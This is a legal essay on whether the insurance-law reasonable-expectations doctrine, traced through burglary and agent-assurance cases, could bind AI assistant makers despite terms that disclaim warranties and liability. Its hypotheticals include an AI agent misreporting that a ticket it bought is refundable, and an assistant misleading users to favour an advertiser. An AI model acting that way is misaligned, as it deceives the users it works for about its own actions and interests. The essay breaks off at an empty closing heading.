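# What Users May Reasonably Expect of AI Assistants, Whatever the Terms Say

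## What the terms of AI assistants say, and the insurance rule that could override them

Under the reasonable expectations doctrine in American insurance law, a court can give policyholders the cover they reasonably expected, even if the wording of the policy denies it. The law professor Robert Keeton put the doctrine into its modern form in 1970. He argued from the fact that insurers write the contracts and know that customers accept them unread. People sign up for AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in much the same way, and the companies' terms disclaim nearly every promise a user might think they had made.

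Suppose a subscriber who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT asks one of its agents to buy a refundable plane ticket to a wedding. The agent buys a $900 ticket and wrongly tells her that the fare is refundable. The wedding is postponed, she cancels, and the airline keeps her money. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls these agents "dots", and one sentence in its *Service terms* (2026) covers her case: "You are responsible for transactions made on your behalf." For errors, the company directs users to their bank or payment provider. She probably assumed that the agent would do what she asked, or at least tell her truthfully what it had done, but OpenAI's terms promise neither.

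### Contracts that almost nobody reads

She agreed to that sentence by using the product. Lawyers call this a contract of adhesion, a standard contract that one side writes and the other can only accept or refuse. OpenAI won't negotiate a different clause with her, just as an insurer won't rewrite its policy for one household.

She also very probably never saw the sentence. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. The study predates ChatGPT and covers software shoppers, so it is only a guide to what AI users do. *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012), which also used software shoppers' clicks, found that displaying the terms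 more prominently had little effect on how many people read them, and that those who did read them were equally likely to buy whatever the terms said.

Bakos and colleagues identify the obstacle as reading and understanding the terms, since finding them takes a shopper almost no effort. An AI assistant could in principle help by summarizing terms that a user pastes in, but it would be surprising if many users did this. Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), in *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print*, considers it no longer controversial that most people skip the small print, and finds it somewhat puzzling that the law still relies on small print to protect them and that everyone still assumes courts will enforce it.

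### What each clause does to a complaint

For *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (2026), the law professors Newman and Sawicki collected the terms of 86 generative AI tools between January and May 2025. They started from a venture capital firm's list of the fifty most visited products and a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to track. At least two research assistants coded each set of terms, and the professors settled any differences. Their percentages count products, so a niche image editor counts as much as ChatGPT. The terms for a product called Janitor AI appear to send disputes to the courts of a "Netherlands County" in California, which does not exist. This suggests that the company did not read its own terms carefully.

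The subscriber with the $900 ticket might try several legal routes to get her money back, and most of these contracts have a clause that addresses each one.

Her most obvious complaint is that the product did not do what it was supposed to do. In law, that is a claim about a warranty, a promise about the quality of a product. Fortnow and Kim's *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services* explains how warranties arise under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model sales statute that every American state has largely adopted. A seller makes an express warranty by stating facts about the product, for instance in an advertisement. The code also adds implied warranties, chiefly that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. But 97.7% of the tools exclude or limit warranties through disclaimers, which are terms that deny a promise or a liability.

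OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, provide the service "as is", a phrase sellers can use under the Uniform Commercial Code to disclaim implied warranties. The company also declines to warrant that the service will be "uninterrupted, accurate or error free". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which govern Claude, contain similar disclaimers in capital letters, which the company says it uses "to make sure that you see it". The capitals also serve a legal purpose, because the code requires a disclaimer of implied warranties to be conspicuous. However, the code applies to goods, and a chatbot on a website is probably a service. If so, subscribers may have had no implied warranty to lose, although courts sometimes apply the code to services by analogy.

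She might instead claim negligence, arguing that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care in building an agent that misdescribes fares. The terms of 84.9% of the tools purport to void such claims. Some companies write that the user assumes the risk. Others disclaim all liability of any kind, which goes further than anything found in earlier studies of online terms, and Newman and Sawicki think it is unclear whether courts will enforce these disclaimers. They are less hopeful that users can escape ordinary negligence waivers, because American courts generally enforce them, and increasingly so. OpenAI has users agree that any use of outputs is "at your sole risk". Anthropic's version, "solely at your own risk", also covers what it calls Actions, the things Claude does on a user's behalf, such as operating software. Anthropic also excludes damages for negligence, even foreseeable ones.

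She may have relied on something OpenAI announced elsewhere, in an advertisement or a launch video. But 67.4% of the tools have a merger clause, under which the written contract replaces all earlier promises and statements. OpenAI's clause displaces "any prior or contemporaneous agreements" between the company and the user. Fortnow and Kim point out that the code does not let a seller disclaim an express warranty outright, but a merger clause and a disclaimer together may stop the buyer from proving that the seller made one.

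Merger clauses matter more for AI than for most products because AI developers publish long documents about how their models should behave. The best known are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Neither company lists its document as part of its consumer contract, so a user who reads in one of these documents that the assistant should be honest will find it hard to sue on that sentence as a contractual promise.

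If she still has a claim, the terms may limit where and how she can bring it. Of the 86 sets of terms, 54.7% have an arbitration clause, nearly always a mandatory one, so a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge and jury. And 51.2% bar users from joining a class action, usually alongside arbitration. For a $900 loss, the bar on class actions may well matter more than arbitration, since hardly anyone hires a lawyer over one plane ticket. OpenAI's terms include both, with an exception for small claims court. Users can opt out of arbitration by submitting a form within 30 days of opening an account, but they have to know about it. Anthropic's consumer terms have no arbitration clause and send all disputes to the courts of San Francisco. Arbitration clauses are, if anything, a little less common among AI companies than among other online businesses. Newman and Sawicki cite an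 earlier survey of other industries that found them in 66% of online terms.

The contract can also change after she signs up. In 96.5% of the sets of terms, one party can alter them without the other's consent, and in 88.4% that party is expressly the provider alone. More than half of the 86 providers don't have to give meaningful notice. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm users. Anthropic may revise its terms at its discretion, and treats continued use as acceptance. So a helpful term that she relied on at sign-up might be gone by the time she complains. Most American courts enforce these clauses, though some judges have refused to. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that Continental Finance's arbitration agreement wasn't binding because the company could rewrite its contract at will.

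Even if she gets past all of this and wins, the terms limit how much she can recover. The terms of 83.7% of the tools fix or cap damages, with flat sums ranging from $50 to $500. OpenAI's cap is the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service over the previous 12 months. Her cap is therefore $240, and she would bear the other $660 of her $900 loss. Anthropic uses the previous six months of payments, so a user paying $20 a month for Claude could recover up to $120. Someone on a free plan could recover up to $100 from either company.

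Despite their capital letters, both companies' disclaimers apply only as far as the law permits, because a contract cannot override mandatory legal rules. But users cannot tell from the terms which clauses a court would refuse to enforce. Newman and Sawicki note that firms often use negligence waivers even where courts will not enforce them, presumably because the waivers discourage complaints.

More mandatory rules protect European users, but the companies promise them no more in writing. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the terms of six assistants from the position of a consumer in the European Union, as they stood on November 6, 2025: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral's Le Chat. Two annotators answered the same 59 questions about each service. They found no assurance of performance, stability or accuracy in any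 of the six, and no clear description of the features a user would get. All six providers could change the service without notice.

Each company presented the same terms to free and paying customers. Anthropic's index of its terms and policies lists a single set of terms for Claude's free and paid individual plans. This is unusual. Fortnow and Kim observe that "as is" clauses are common for test versions and free services, but much less common for products people pay for.

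All six companies also made the user solely responsible for the assistant's outputs. Pandit and colleagues consider that unworkable, because an output depends on a model the company trained and on instructions the company adds, out of the user's sight, to whatever the user types. They also argue that companies market these assistants as general-purpose tools and advertise particular uses for them, which likely leads consumers to assume that the companies designed the service for those uses, though the terms give no such assurance. Their claim about consumers is plausible, but the study did not test it, since it covered only what companies wrote.

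### Keeton's rule

Courts have older tools for dealing with standard contracts. One is contra proferentem, the rule that a court reads unclear wording against the party that wrote it. It would do little for the subscriber, because "You are responsible for transactions" is clear. Another is unconscionability, which lets a court refuse to enforce a term that is unfair in substance and that the company obtained unfairly. Newman and Sawicki call it a high hurdle. Even if a court struck out a disclaimer as unconscionable, that would not establish a promise that the agent's messages would be true.

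Park (2012), in *What to Reasonably Expect in the Coming Years*, traces the modern doctrine of reasonable expectations to Keeton's article *Insurance Law Rights at Variance with Policy Provisions*, though several courts had already applied parts of the idea. As Keeton stated it, courts will honour "the objectively reasonable expectations of applicants and intended beneficiaries" about what an insurance contract contains, "even though painstaking study of the policy provisions would have negated those expectations".

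The word "objectively" means that a policyholder's private hopes don't count. The test is what a layperson with ordinary familiarity with that kind of insurance would expect. Keeton argued that an objective test makes legal rights more predictable and is fairer to the other policyholders, whose premiums pay for every successful claim.

The words about painstaking study mean that a policyholder can win even if a close reading would have revealed the exclusion, so clear drafting is no defence. Keeton justified this by arguing that insurers know "ordinarily policyholders will not in fact read their policies". On this view, an insurer should not profit from an exclusion that surprises someone when it expected nobody to read the document.

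Keeton allowed an exception that matters a good deal for AI. An insurer can make a limitation binding by pointing it out to the customer at the time of the sale, because the limitation then won't surprise the customer later.

Only the strong form of the doctrine, which overrides even unambiguous wording, would help the subscriber. Some courts have adopted only an ambiguity form, in which judges use reasonable expectations to choose between possible meanings of unclear wording. Park reports the view that this form is virtually indistinguishable from contra proferentem.

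### Whether a similar rule should bind AI developers

Applied to AI assistants, the strong form would hold developers to a minimum standard of conduct whatever their terms say. Most of the facts Keeton relied on also hold here. The terms are standard, users cannot bargain over them and do not read them, and the companies almost certainly know this.

It is harder to say what the baseline would contain. An insurance policy is a promise to pay for certain losses, and the parties argue about what it covers. The terms of an AI assistant contain almost no promises, so users' expectations would have to come from elsewhere, such as the advertising, the behaviour specification or the way the product presents itself. Accuracy is a poor candidate for the baseline, because anyone ordinarily familiar with chatbots knows that they make mistakes, and OpenAI and Anthropic both state in their terms that outputs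 "may not always be accurate".

Honesty and not acting against the user look like better candidates. Someone who accepts that an agent may buy the wrong ticket has not accepted that it may misreport which ticket it bought, still less that it may choose the ticket because somebody else profits from the sale. Mistakes are not always easy to tell from dishonesty, though, and the subscriber sees the same message in both cases. The agent's message was a mistake if the agent misread the airline's fare rules, but if it correctly registered the fare as non-refundable and wrote the opposite, the message was much closer to a lie, whether or not a program can lie.

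Keeton's exception would apply here as well. A plain sentence on the sign-up screen might count as calling a limitation to users' attention, but a warning in capitals inside a document that perhaps one visitor in five hundred opens would not. Developers could easily add a warning about mistakes to that screen. They would be much more reluctant to warn new customers there that the assistant may mislead them about what it has done, or may favour another party's interests over theirs. Under a rule like Keeton's, a developer would have to give that warning or keep to the baseline.

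The insurance comparison does not settle whether courts or legislatures should force that choice on developers. Insurers sell a fairly uniform product and spread its cost over a pool of premiums. An AI developer serves someone drafting a poem and someone planning a divorce under the same terms, often for free. If a judge guessed wrong about what users expect, the mistake would apply to all of their contracts at once.

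## How the doctrine decides an insurance dispute

Judges in insurance cases have used much the same method for decades to estimate what customers expect. They establish that the contract was a standard form whose wording the buyer had no say in. They work out what the buyer expected and where the expectation came from, which might be the name of the policy or a remark by the insurer's agent. If an ordinary buyer in the same position would have expected the same thing, they refuse to enforce the term that conflicts with the expectation, or they give it a narrower meaning. Few opinions set these steps out in order, but the best-known burglary cases cover all of them.

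### A burglary that left no marks outside

C & J Fertilizer ran a plant in Olds, Iowa, and held two policies from Allied Mutual that covered burglary. The plant's employees locked the building on Saturday, April 18, 1970. On Monday they found the front office door unlocked and an inner storeroom empty of chemicals worth $9,582. Someone had broken open the storeroom door with tools and also taken about $400 worth of office and shop equipment. Tyre tracks ran through the mud to and from a plexiglas door on the outside of the warehouse. A person could force that door without leaving a mark.

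Allied refused to pay because of the definition of burglary on page three. The definition covered only burglaries in which the thief entered by force and left "visible marks made by tools, explosives, electricity or chemicals", or physical damage, on the exterior of the building at the point of entry. The trial judge found this wording unambiguous. He also thought the evidence fitted theft by an employee with a key as well as it fitted a break-in, and he ruled for Allied.

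The Supreme Court of Iowa reversed that ruling in *C & J Fertilizer v. Allied Mutual* (1975), which Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reprints. The majority considered it generally recognized that policyholders don't read form policies and wouldn't understand them if they did, and this buyer received his policy only after the purchase. Iowa law required the state's insurance commissioner to approve policy forms, but the majority held that courts could still review approved forms. AI companies' terms go through no comparable approval.

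To explain what the buyer had agreed to, the majority turned to the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn. He argued that a customer who accepts a standard form specifically agrees only to the few points the parties discussed and to the broad type of transaction. The customer also gives a "blanket assent" to any other terms that are "not unreasonable or indecent" and that don't change the reasonable meaning of the discussed points. Llewellyn thought that much of the fine print passes this test, so a court that follows him enforces most of a form the customer hasn't read and strikes out only the terms that fail it.

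Allied's agent had discussed burglary with C & J. He knew the company handled farm chemicals, inspected its building and suggested security measures. He also said that there had to be visible evidence of a burglary. The majority took this to mean evidence that an outsider had committed the theft, which the tracks and the broken storeroom door supplied. The agent evidently understood it the same way. He was openly surprised when Allied denied the claim, and he testified that "the thought didn't enter my mind that it wasn't covered". It is hard to see why C & J should have expected an exclusion that the agent who sold the policy did not.

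The majority also compared the definition with ordinary speech, in which a stranger who comes in and steals is a burglar whether or not the door is damaged. It called the clause an exclusion "masking as a definition" that made Allied's duty to pay depend on the burglar's skill. C & J's president, a 37-year-old farmer with a high school education, had looked at the list of coverages and the amounts but could not recall reading the definition.

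Justice LeGrand dissented. According to Lexplug's *C & J Fertilizer, Inc. v. Allied Mutual Insurance Co*, he found the definition clear and thought it served the legitimate purpose of protecting insurers from fraud and inside jobs. He rejected the fine-print argument because Allied had printed the whole policy in uniform, legible type. He also pointed to testimony from a company officer who said he had known of the provision.

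That testimony is the strongest point against the majority. Under Keeton's rule, a limitation binds buyers who knew about it when they bought the policy. If the officer knew that the marks had to be on the outside of the building, C & J should have lost even under the strong form of the doctrine. The majority saw no evidence that the company knew of the definition before the theft. Perhaps the officer knew only that some visible marks were required, which would fit both accounts, but then the dissent's argument would be much weaker. Although the two sides argued about freedom to contract, much of their disagreement was about how specific a warning the buyer had received.

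The majority gave two alternative grounds for its decision: unconscionability and an implied warranty that the policy was fit for its intended purpose. Gui (1976), in *Burglary Insurance Policies; Reasonable Expectations; Unconscionability; Application of Implied Warranty of Fitness*, treated the warranty ground as the landmark part of the ruling. It could matter for chatbots, which may fall outside the Uniform Commercial Code's implied warranties because they are probably not goods. The Iowa majority found a warranty in an insurance policy even though a policy is not goods either.

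### The same clause in Minnesota

Ten years later the Supreme Court of Minnesota, in *Atwater Creamery Co. v. Western Nat. Mut.* (1985), considered a definition almost identical to Allied's. The creamery kept farm chemicals for sale in a separate building. Over a weekend in April 1977 someone took chemicals worth $15,587.40, apparently loaded them onto a truck parked inside, and drove off through a sliding door that locked with turnbuckles. The truck turned up near the town dump with the key in the ignition. Inside the building, two of the three doors to a storage bin were ajar and their padlocks were missing, but no door showed any damage.

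These facts were weaker for the policyholder than those in Iowa in one respect, since here even the interior doors had no marks. The insurer's agent also swore that he had mentioned the forcible-entry requirement to the plant manager and the board, though he could not say when, and none of them remembered it. Other facts were stronger. Investigators had ruled out past and present employees, the trial court had accepted that the building was secure, and the insurer had paid the creamery for two earlier burglaries under the same policy. The board kept that policy in a safe and had never read it. The plant manager had tried to read it but gave up because he could not understand it.

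The court could have reached a verdict for the creamery by several established routes, and it went through them one by one:

- A Georgia court had found the same definition ambiguous and read it in the policyholder's favour. The Minnesota majority thought the definition was perfectly clear.
- Courts in Maine and Kentucky had looked to the purpose of the requirement, which is to prevent inside jobs and encourage people to lock up, and had declined to apply it where neither was at issue. The majority was uncomfortable with this because an insurer has a right to limit the risks it takes on.
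- Courts in Kansas, Texas and New York had treated visible marks as merely one way to prove a burglary. The majority replied that this amounted to ignoring the definition.

The court then applied the strong form of the doctrine. It reasoned that no one who buys something called burglary insurance would expect it to exclude burglars skilled enough to leave no trace. A definition that works as a hidden exclusion therefore cannot override the buyer's reasonable expectations.

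The court said that an insurer remains free to exclude skilled burglars if it communicates the exclusion clearly. This respects the insurer's right to limit its risks better than the approaches the court had just rejected, although the creamery's insurer would have paid the same sum under those too. A court that looks only to the purpose of the clause would override the exclusion even for a customer who had read and understood it.

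All nine justices agreed that the insurer had to pay, but four declined to adopt the strong form. Justice Simonett, joined by the other three, wrote a one-sentence concurrence saying that he would consider expectations only where the policy was ambiguous, and that this one was. Morris (1986), in *Great Expectations for the Reasonable Expectations Doctrine*, therefore called the holding somewhat tenuous on this point. The split also shows how much the ambiguity form leaves to the individual judge, since five justices found a sentence in the policy clear and precise and the other four found it ambiguous.

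### Three versions, one burglary

Courts that say they follow the doctrine apply different versions of it. The ambiguity form requires unclear wording, the strong form does not, and a middle version covers clauses that are clear once found but that few buyers would find or understand. Park cites a 1996 Oklahoma case in which the court required either ambiguity or an exclusion that was "masked" by technical or obscure language or that the insurer had hidden in the policy. He counts four versions because he separates courts that look only for hidden terms from those that, like Oklahoma's, also accept ambiguity.

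The outcome of the Iowa theft case depends on which version of the doctrine the judge applies. Under the ambiguity form, Allied should win because the requirement of marks on the exterior has only one natural meaning. Lexplug's *Markline Co., Inc. v. Travelers Ins. Co* describes a 1981 Massachusetts case with that result. A shop's burglar alarm went off in June 1974, after the president and an employee had locked up for the day, and a July inventory revealed missing merchandise. The policy required visible marks, and the court enforced it as written. Under the middle version, C & J should win because Allied had put what was really an exclusion into a definition on page three. C & J also wins under the strong form, and the actual Iowa decision is an example of that form.

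The middle version and the strong form could lead to different results if the facts were slightly different. Suppose Allied had printed the requirement in bold on the front page and the buyer had still not read it. A court applying the middle version would enforce the clause, because Allied had not hidden it. A court applying the strong form would still have to ask what an ordinary buyer expects of burglary insurance, although the bold type would make the buyer's ignorance harder to excuse. If the agent had explained the exact requirement before the sale, C & J should lose under every version of the doctrine.

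| | Definition on page three | Requirement in bold on the front page | Agent explains the requirement before the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity form | Insurer wins, unless the judge finds the wording unclear | Insurer wins | Insurer wins |
| Middle version | Buyer wins | Insurer wins | Insurer wins |
| Strong form | Buyer wins | Buyer may still win | Insurer wins |

Court decisions don't always fit neatly into one form of the doctrine. Open Casebook's *Atwater Creamery Co. v. Western National Mutual Insurance Co* presents that decision as the classic strong-form case. But the legal writer Stephen Ware, in a classification that Park reproduces, puts Minnesota, where the case was decided, among the states that look for fine print. Both readings are defensible. The court said it did not need to find the policy ambiguous, but its holding concerns definitions that work as exclusions, and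 it stressed that the insurer had hidden the one in this policy.

Fett (1992), in *The Reasonable Expectations Doctrine*, argued that the ambiguity form applies expectations in the wrong cases. Courts already read unclear wording against the insurer, so in her view they should do that first and turn to expectations only when the wording is clear and the older rules don't settle the dispute. Under the ambiguity form, she wrote, judges who want a fair result invent ambiguities, and nobody can then predict which clauses will hold. Her criticism seems right about the Minnesota concurrence, which called the definition ambiguous without identifying the unclear word. The strong form is also unpredictable, though, because the judge has to decide what ordinary people expect.

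The choice of version would matter a great deal to AI companies. The ambiguity version would leave OpenAI's sentence on transactions in place. Under the middle version, the result would depend on how well OpenAI had displayed that sentence to people signing up, so Anthropic and OpenAI could satisfy the court by redesigning a screen. A court applying the strong version would also consider what the product led people to expect.

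### What the agent told the car dealer

In both burglary cases the expectation came mostly from the kind of insurance the company had bought. In the Arizona Supreme Court's *Darner Motor Sales, Inc. v. Universal Underwriters Ins. Co.* (1984), it came from a particular conversation. Darner, a car dealer, also rented out cars, and its rental form listed customers' liability cover as $100,000 for any one injury and $300,000 for any one accident. When a renewed policy arrived from Universal in 1975, Joel Darner read it and noticed limits of only $15,000 and $30,000 for people renting his cars. He called Universal's agent, John Brent Doxsee, who came to see him.

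Darner and his former sales manager both testified that Doxsee then told Darner not to worry, because a second, broader policy would raise the cover for renters to the higher limits. Doxsee could not recall the conversation. Darner never read the second policy. He said it was "like reading a book", and after the agent's assurance he saw no need to. The office manager did not really read it either, because Doxsee would occasionally come by, take pages out of the loose-leaf binder and put in new ones.

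About twenty months later a man renting one of the cars injured a pedestrian, who recovered $60,000 from him. Universal paid $15,000. The second policy had the higher limits, but Universal argued that people who rented cars fell outside the policy's definition of "insured". Darner had to bear the other $45,000 and sued Universal and Doxsee. Two lower courts ruled against Darner without a trial. The court of appeals reasoned that nobody who has received a clear policy can claim more than its terms provide, even if the agent's assurances were part of the reason he did not read it.

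The Arizona Supreme Court considered that statement too broad. It had to take the facts in the light most favourable to Darner, so it did not decide whether Doxsee had given the assurance. According to Casemine's *Estoppel in Standardized Insurance Contracts*, the court reversed and let the claims go forward.

An agent's word might have counted for less elsewhere. An older rule, estoppel, prevents a party from going back on a statement that someone else has relied on. But Morris notes that Minnesota's courts would not use estoppel to enlarge an insurance policy, and he cites a 1984 Minnesota appeal that a policyholder lost even though the agent had told him he was covered. Another obstacle is the parol evidence rule, which keeps out evidence of earlier or oral agreements that contradict a complete written contract. Morris sees a direct conflict between that rule and the strong form of the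 doctrine, which invites such evidence. A company that adds a merger clause to its contract is trying to secure the rule's protection in advance.

An AI company may well face a case like Darner's. Suppose a subscriber asks ChatGPT whether OpenAI will refund her if one of its agents buys the wrong ticket, and the assistant wrongly answers yes. She has a specific assurance from the company's own product that contradicts its terms, and a better record of it than Darner had of his talk with Doxsee. OpenAI would presumably reply that it warns users in its terms not to treat outputs as accurate. Insurance customers get no such warning about an agent, so a court might find her reliance less reasonable than Darner's.

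### Section 211(3) and the term a customer would have refused

The Arizona court took its test from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of American case law, which influences courts but does not bind them. According to Past Paper Hero's *Darner Motor Sales, Inc. v. Universal Underwriters Ins. Co*, the court relied on section 211(3) even for clear terms. Under that subsection, a term in a standard contract is not part of the agreement if the company had reason to believe that the customer would not have accepted the contract had they known it contained the term.

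Under the official commentary on section 211, a court may infer that the company had reason to believe the customer would have refused the contract if he had known about a term. It may do so if the term is bizarre or oppressive, "eviscerates" something the parties expressly agreed, or eliminates the main purpose of the transaction. The inference grows stronger if the customer never had an opportunity to read the term, or if the company made it illegible or hid it. The commentary compares the customer to a debtor who gives his creditor a cheque with the amount left blank, which authorizes the creditor to fill in a number but not an infinite one.

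Some of the commentary's examples show which printed terms take effect. A buyer of burglary insurance who has seen only a short provisional document is still bound by the insurer's usual clauses on cancellation and on suing within a year, because such clauses are normal. A denial of liability does not protect a ship repairer who prints it in a bid in type too small to read without a magnifying glass. A seller's typed specifications describe an electric generator as producing 1,136 kilowatts, and the printed terms disclaim all warranties not stated in the documents. The disclaimer does not affect the promise of 1,136 kilowatts.

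On Darner's account, his case closely fits the commentary's "eviscerates" sign, because he and Doxsee had agreed on a level of cover for renters and a definition in an unread binder took it away. The burglary cases fit the sign about the purpose of the transaction, but less closely. A policy that pays only when burglars leave visible marks still covers some burglaries, so the exclusion partly defeats the purpose without eliminating it.

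Section 211(3) and Keeton's rule overlap, but Keeton's rule depends on what the customer could reasonably expect, while Section 211(3) depends on what the company had reason to believe about the customer. Section 211(3) is harder for the customer to meet, because a surprising term stays in the contract if he would have signed anyway. The Minnesota court observed that burglary insurers generally used this definition, so a creamery that understood it might have bought the policy regardless, for lack of a better one. Courts avoid this problem by inferring from how bad the term is that the customer would have refused it, without requiring proof.

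Users of AI assistants would face a worse version of the same difficulty. The study of software shoppers described earlier found that what the terms said did not affect whether the few who read them bought the software. A developer could cite this finding to argue that it had no reason to believe anyone would have refused. Users could reply that those shoppers were reading ordinary licence terms. A clause that allowed an assistant to mislead its user on behalf of an advertiser would be much stranger, and would fit the commentary's signs much better than a clause that makes users bear the losses from mistakes.

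Another limit, which insurance cases tend to obscure, is that section 211(3) removes terms but does not supply them. When a court strikes out a narrow definition of burglary, the insurer's promise to pay for burglaries remains, and the word takes its ordinary meaning. If a court struck out OpenAI's sentence on transactions, the subscriber with the $900 ticket would still need a legal claim, such as negligence, and would have to defeat the cap on damages. Striking out the sentence would only restore the ordinary law that the terms had displaced. She would need some further basis to enforce an expectation that the assistant will be honest.

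Section 211(3) has one large advantage for anyone suing an AI company, because it covers standard contracts of every kind. The Arizona Supreme Court used it in 1992 to decide a case against a medical clinic, although Fett wrote that same year that courts use the reasonable expectations doctrine only for insurance policies. According to the State Bar of Arizona, the clinic wanted to send a patient's lawsuit to arbitration under a form it had given her, and the court refused because the agreement to arbitrate fell outside her reasonable expectations.

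### What courts accept as evidence

The Minnesota court explained how to weigh a buyer's expectation when the doctrine no longer requires ambiguous wording. Unclear wording still counts in the buyer's favour, as one factor among several. A judge also considers whether anyone told the buyer about important but obscure conditions, and whether the public generally knows about the kind of provision in dispute. Buyers may testify to what they expected, but a judge or jury decides whether the expectation was reasonable. Buyers still have some responsibility to read their policies, and the court said that the doctrine, properly used, would leave some of them without cover.

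The product's name matters a lot. Much of the reasoning in both burglary cases relies on the insurers having called their product burglary insurance. Fett, drawing on the insurance scholar Kenneth Abraham, mentions accident policies with misleading names as a recurring type of case. The history between the parties also matters, and the creamery's insurer had paid for two earlier burglaries without objection.

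Judges also look at where a clause appears in the policy. Park quotes a 1997 federal decision from California that lists examples of exclusions courts had refused to enforce. Insurers had put some of them outside the exclusions section, on an overcrowded page, or under a general heading in dense print. In New Jersey, a policy's standard wording cannot contradict the expectations created by the front page, which lists the cover, unless that page clearly warns the buyer.

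Marketing is the evidence most obviously useful against AI companies. Park cites a California appeal court that considered an insurer's advertising and brochures, and accepted that an insurer might have to provide the cover it had advertised despite narrower terms in the policy. West Virginia's highest court held in 1987 that when a master policy conflicts with the material an insurer distributes, the more restrictive provisions do not bind the policyholder. An Illinois court went further in 1983, treating a descriptive brochure as part of the contract. It thought the two together could be ambiguous even though the brochure was expressly subject to the policy's conditions.

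A behaviour specification resembles those brochures because it describes the product more generously than the contract does. But the insurers gave their brochures to customers, and hardly any user of an AI assistant will have seen the specification. A user who had never heard of it would have to show that it shaped her expectations indirectly, through press coverage, advertising or the assistant's own account of itself.

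Whether an expectation is reasonable remains the least settled part of the inquiry. Park notes that courts disagree about whether this is a question of law, for the judge, or a question of fact, which may go to a jury. The Iowa and Minnesota opinions cited no survey of what people think burglary insurance covers. The judges relied on the testimony, the ordinary meaning of "burglary" and their own sense of what a buyer would assume. That was probably good enough for burglary, since it is hard to imagine many customers expecting coverage to depend on whether the thief left signs of forced entry.

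## What became of the doctrine in the courts

A few judges were protecting insurance customers' expectations before Keeton published his rule in 1970. In a 1962 California case, a man had bought life insurance from a vending machine before a business flight. He had to sign the policy and post it before he boarded, and it excluded charter flights. On the return trip he had to make emergency arrangements and died while travelling on a charter plane. California's highest court refused to enforce the exclusion. It reasoned that a traveller would expect cover for the whole trip, including a reasonable substitute flight, and that most people could not have deciphered the policy before boarding. The insurer had put a warning sticker on the machine but left the definition of the key term inside the policy. Four decades later, Justice Cavanagh of Michigan retold the case in his dissent in *Wilkie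 v Auto-Owners Insurance Company*, where the court's opinion by Taylor (2003) abolished the doctrine in that state.

Keeton's article gave courts a doctrine they could adopt by name. According to the law professor Schwarcz, in *Narrowing the Frame*, at least a dozen states did so, and their courts found insurance coverage in a wide range of disputes where the policy's wording clearly denied it. The law professor Roger Henderson surveyed the states in 1990 and predicted "with considerable confidence" that courts in the remaining states would recognize the doctrine too. He was wrong; some courts had already begun to back away from it, and most of the others followed.

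### Early retreats

Several justices of Idaho's Supreme Court endorsed a broad version of the doctrine in 1975, but four years later the court rejected it as unnecessary given older rules. Pennsylvania's court said in 1978 that it would enforce expectations even against unambiguous limits, but in 1983 it upheld a clear exclusion on ordinary contract principles. New Jersey's court confined the doctrine to ambiguous wording in 1979, then returned to a broad version in 1985. *Allen v. Prudential Property & Cas. Ins* (Zimmerman, 1992), which declined to adopt the doctrine in Utah, lists these reversals in its footnotes.

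The Iowa court that decided the fertilizer burglary case later narrowed the doctrine without giving it up. PropertyCasualty360's *Reasonable Expectations* (1996), an article for the insurance trade, describes the 1987 case. Parents of an injured child argued that a $100,000 limit for "each person" applied separately to everyone with a claim arising from the injury. The court ruled for the insurers and said it would apply the doctrine only if a term showed one of the signs in the commentary on section 211 of the Restatement, such as being bizarre or oppressive. It had mentioned these signs in the fertilizer case but had not required them.

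### Utah: a weak case for the policyholder

Blaketta Allen accidentally spilled a pot of boiling water on her two-year-old son. Her husband claimed for the boy's injury under the liability cover in the family's Prudential homeowner's policy, but an endorsement excluded members of the household. Prudential's agent had not mentioned the exclusion at the sale, though he had advised Mr Allen to review the policy when it arrived. The policy came by post about two months later, and neither parent read the endorsement.

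Zimmerman rejected every version of the doctrine that Allen proposed. He knew of no court that enforced expectations merely because a contract was one of adhesion. He also declined to strike out clear terms when the insurer knew, or should have known, that the customer expected something else, chiefly because he thought such a change was for the legislature. He doubted that the version limited to ambiguous terms added anything to contra proferentem, and he found this exclusion clear in any case. He thought older doctrines such as estoppel and unconscionability would deal with overreaching insurers case by case.

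Two of the other four justices joined him. Justice Stewart agreed that Allen should lose, but only because she had shown no reasonable expectation. Her husband had testified that he wanted liability cover "so that I wouldn't get sued". When the family bought a trampoline, he increased the cover because he had heard horror stories about lawsuits, and he fenced the yard on the agent's advice. The family also had health insurance and had claimed on it. On Stewart's reading of the evidence, Prudential would have won even under the strong form, so he called the majority's wholesale rejection of the doctrine dicta, meaning remarks that do not bind later courts.

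Stewart thought a 1987 Pennsylvania case was a better test. A man had specifically asked for disability insurance that would pay whether or not he could get workers' compensation. The insurer took his premium, then moved him to a class without that cover. He received the policy, did not read it, and was injured at work. Despite its earlier retreat, the Pennsylvania court made the insurer pay because the insurer had not told him of the change. Stewart argued that none of Zimmerman's older doctrines would have directly helped him. That seems right, because the exclusion was clear and the agent had made no false statement to support an estoppel.

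Justice Durham, dissenting, wanted Utah to adopt a scheme devised by the law professor Mark Rahdert. Under it, a court would enforce a term if it served a legitimate purpose in defining the risks the policy covered and an average buyer could see that purpose from the wording. The court would look harder at a term that merely gave the insurer a defence, or at a policy that the insurer had marketed as much broader than it was. An AI developer whose terms let its assistant mislead users would have trouble showing that those terms served a legitimate purpose, since it is hard to think of one.

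### Florida and Michigan

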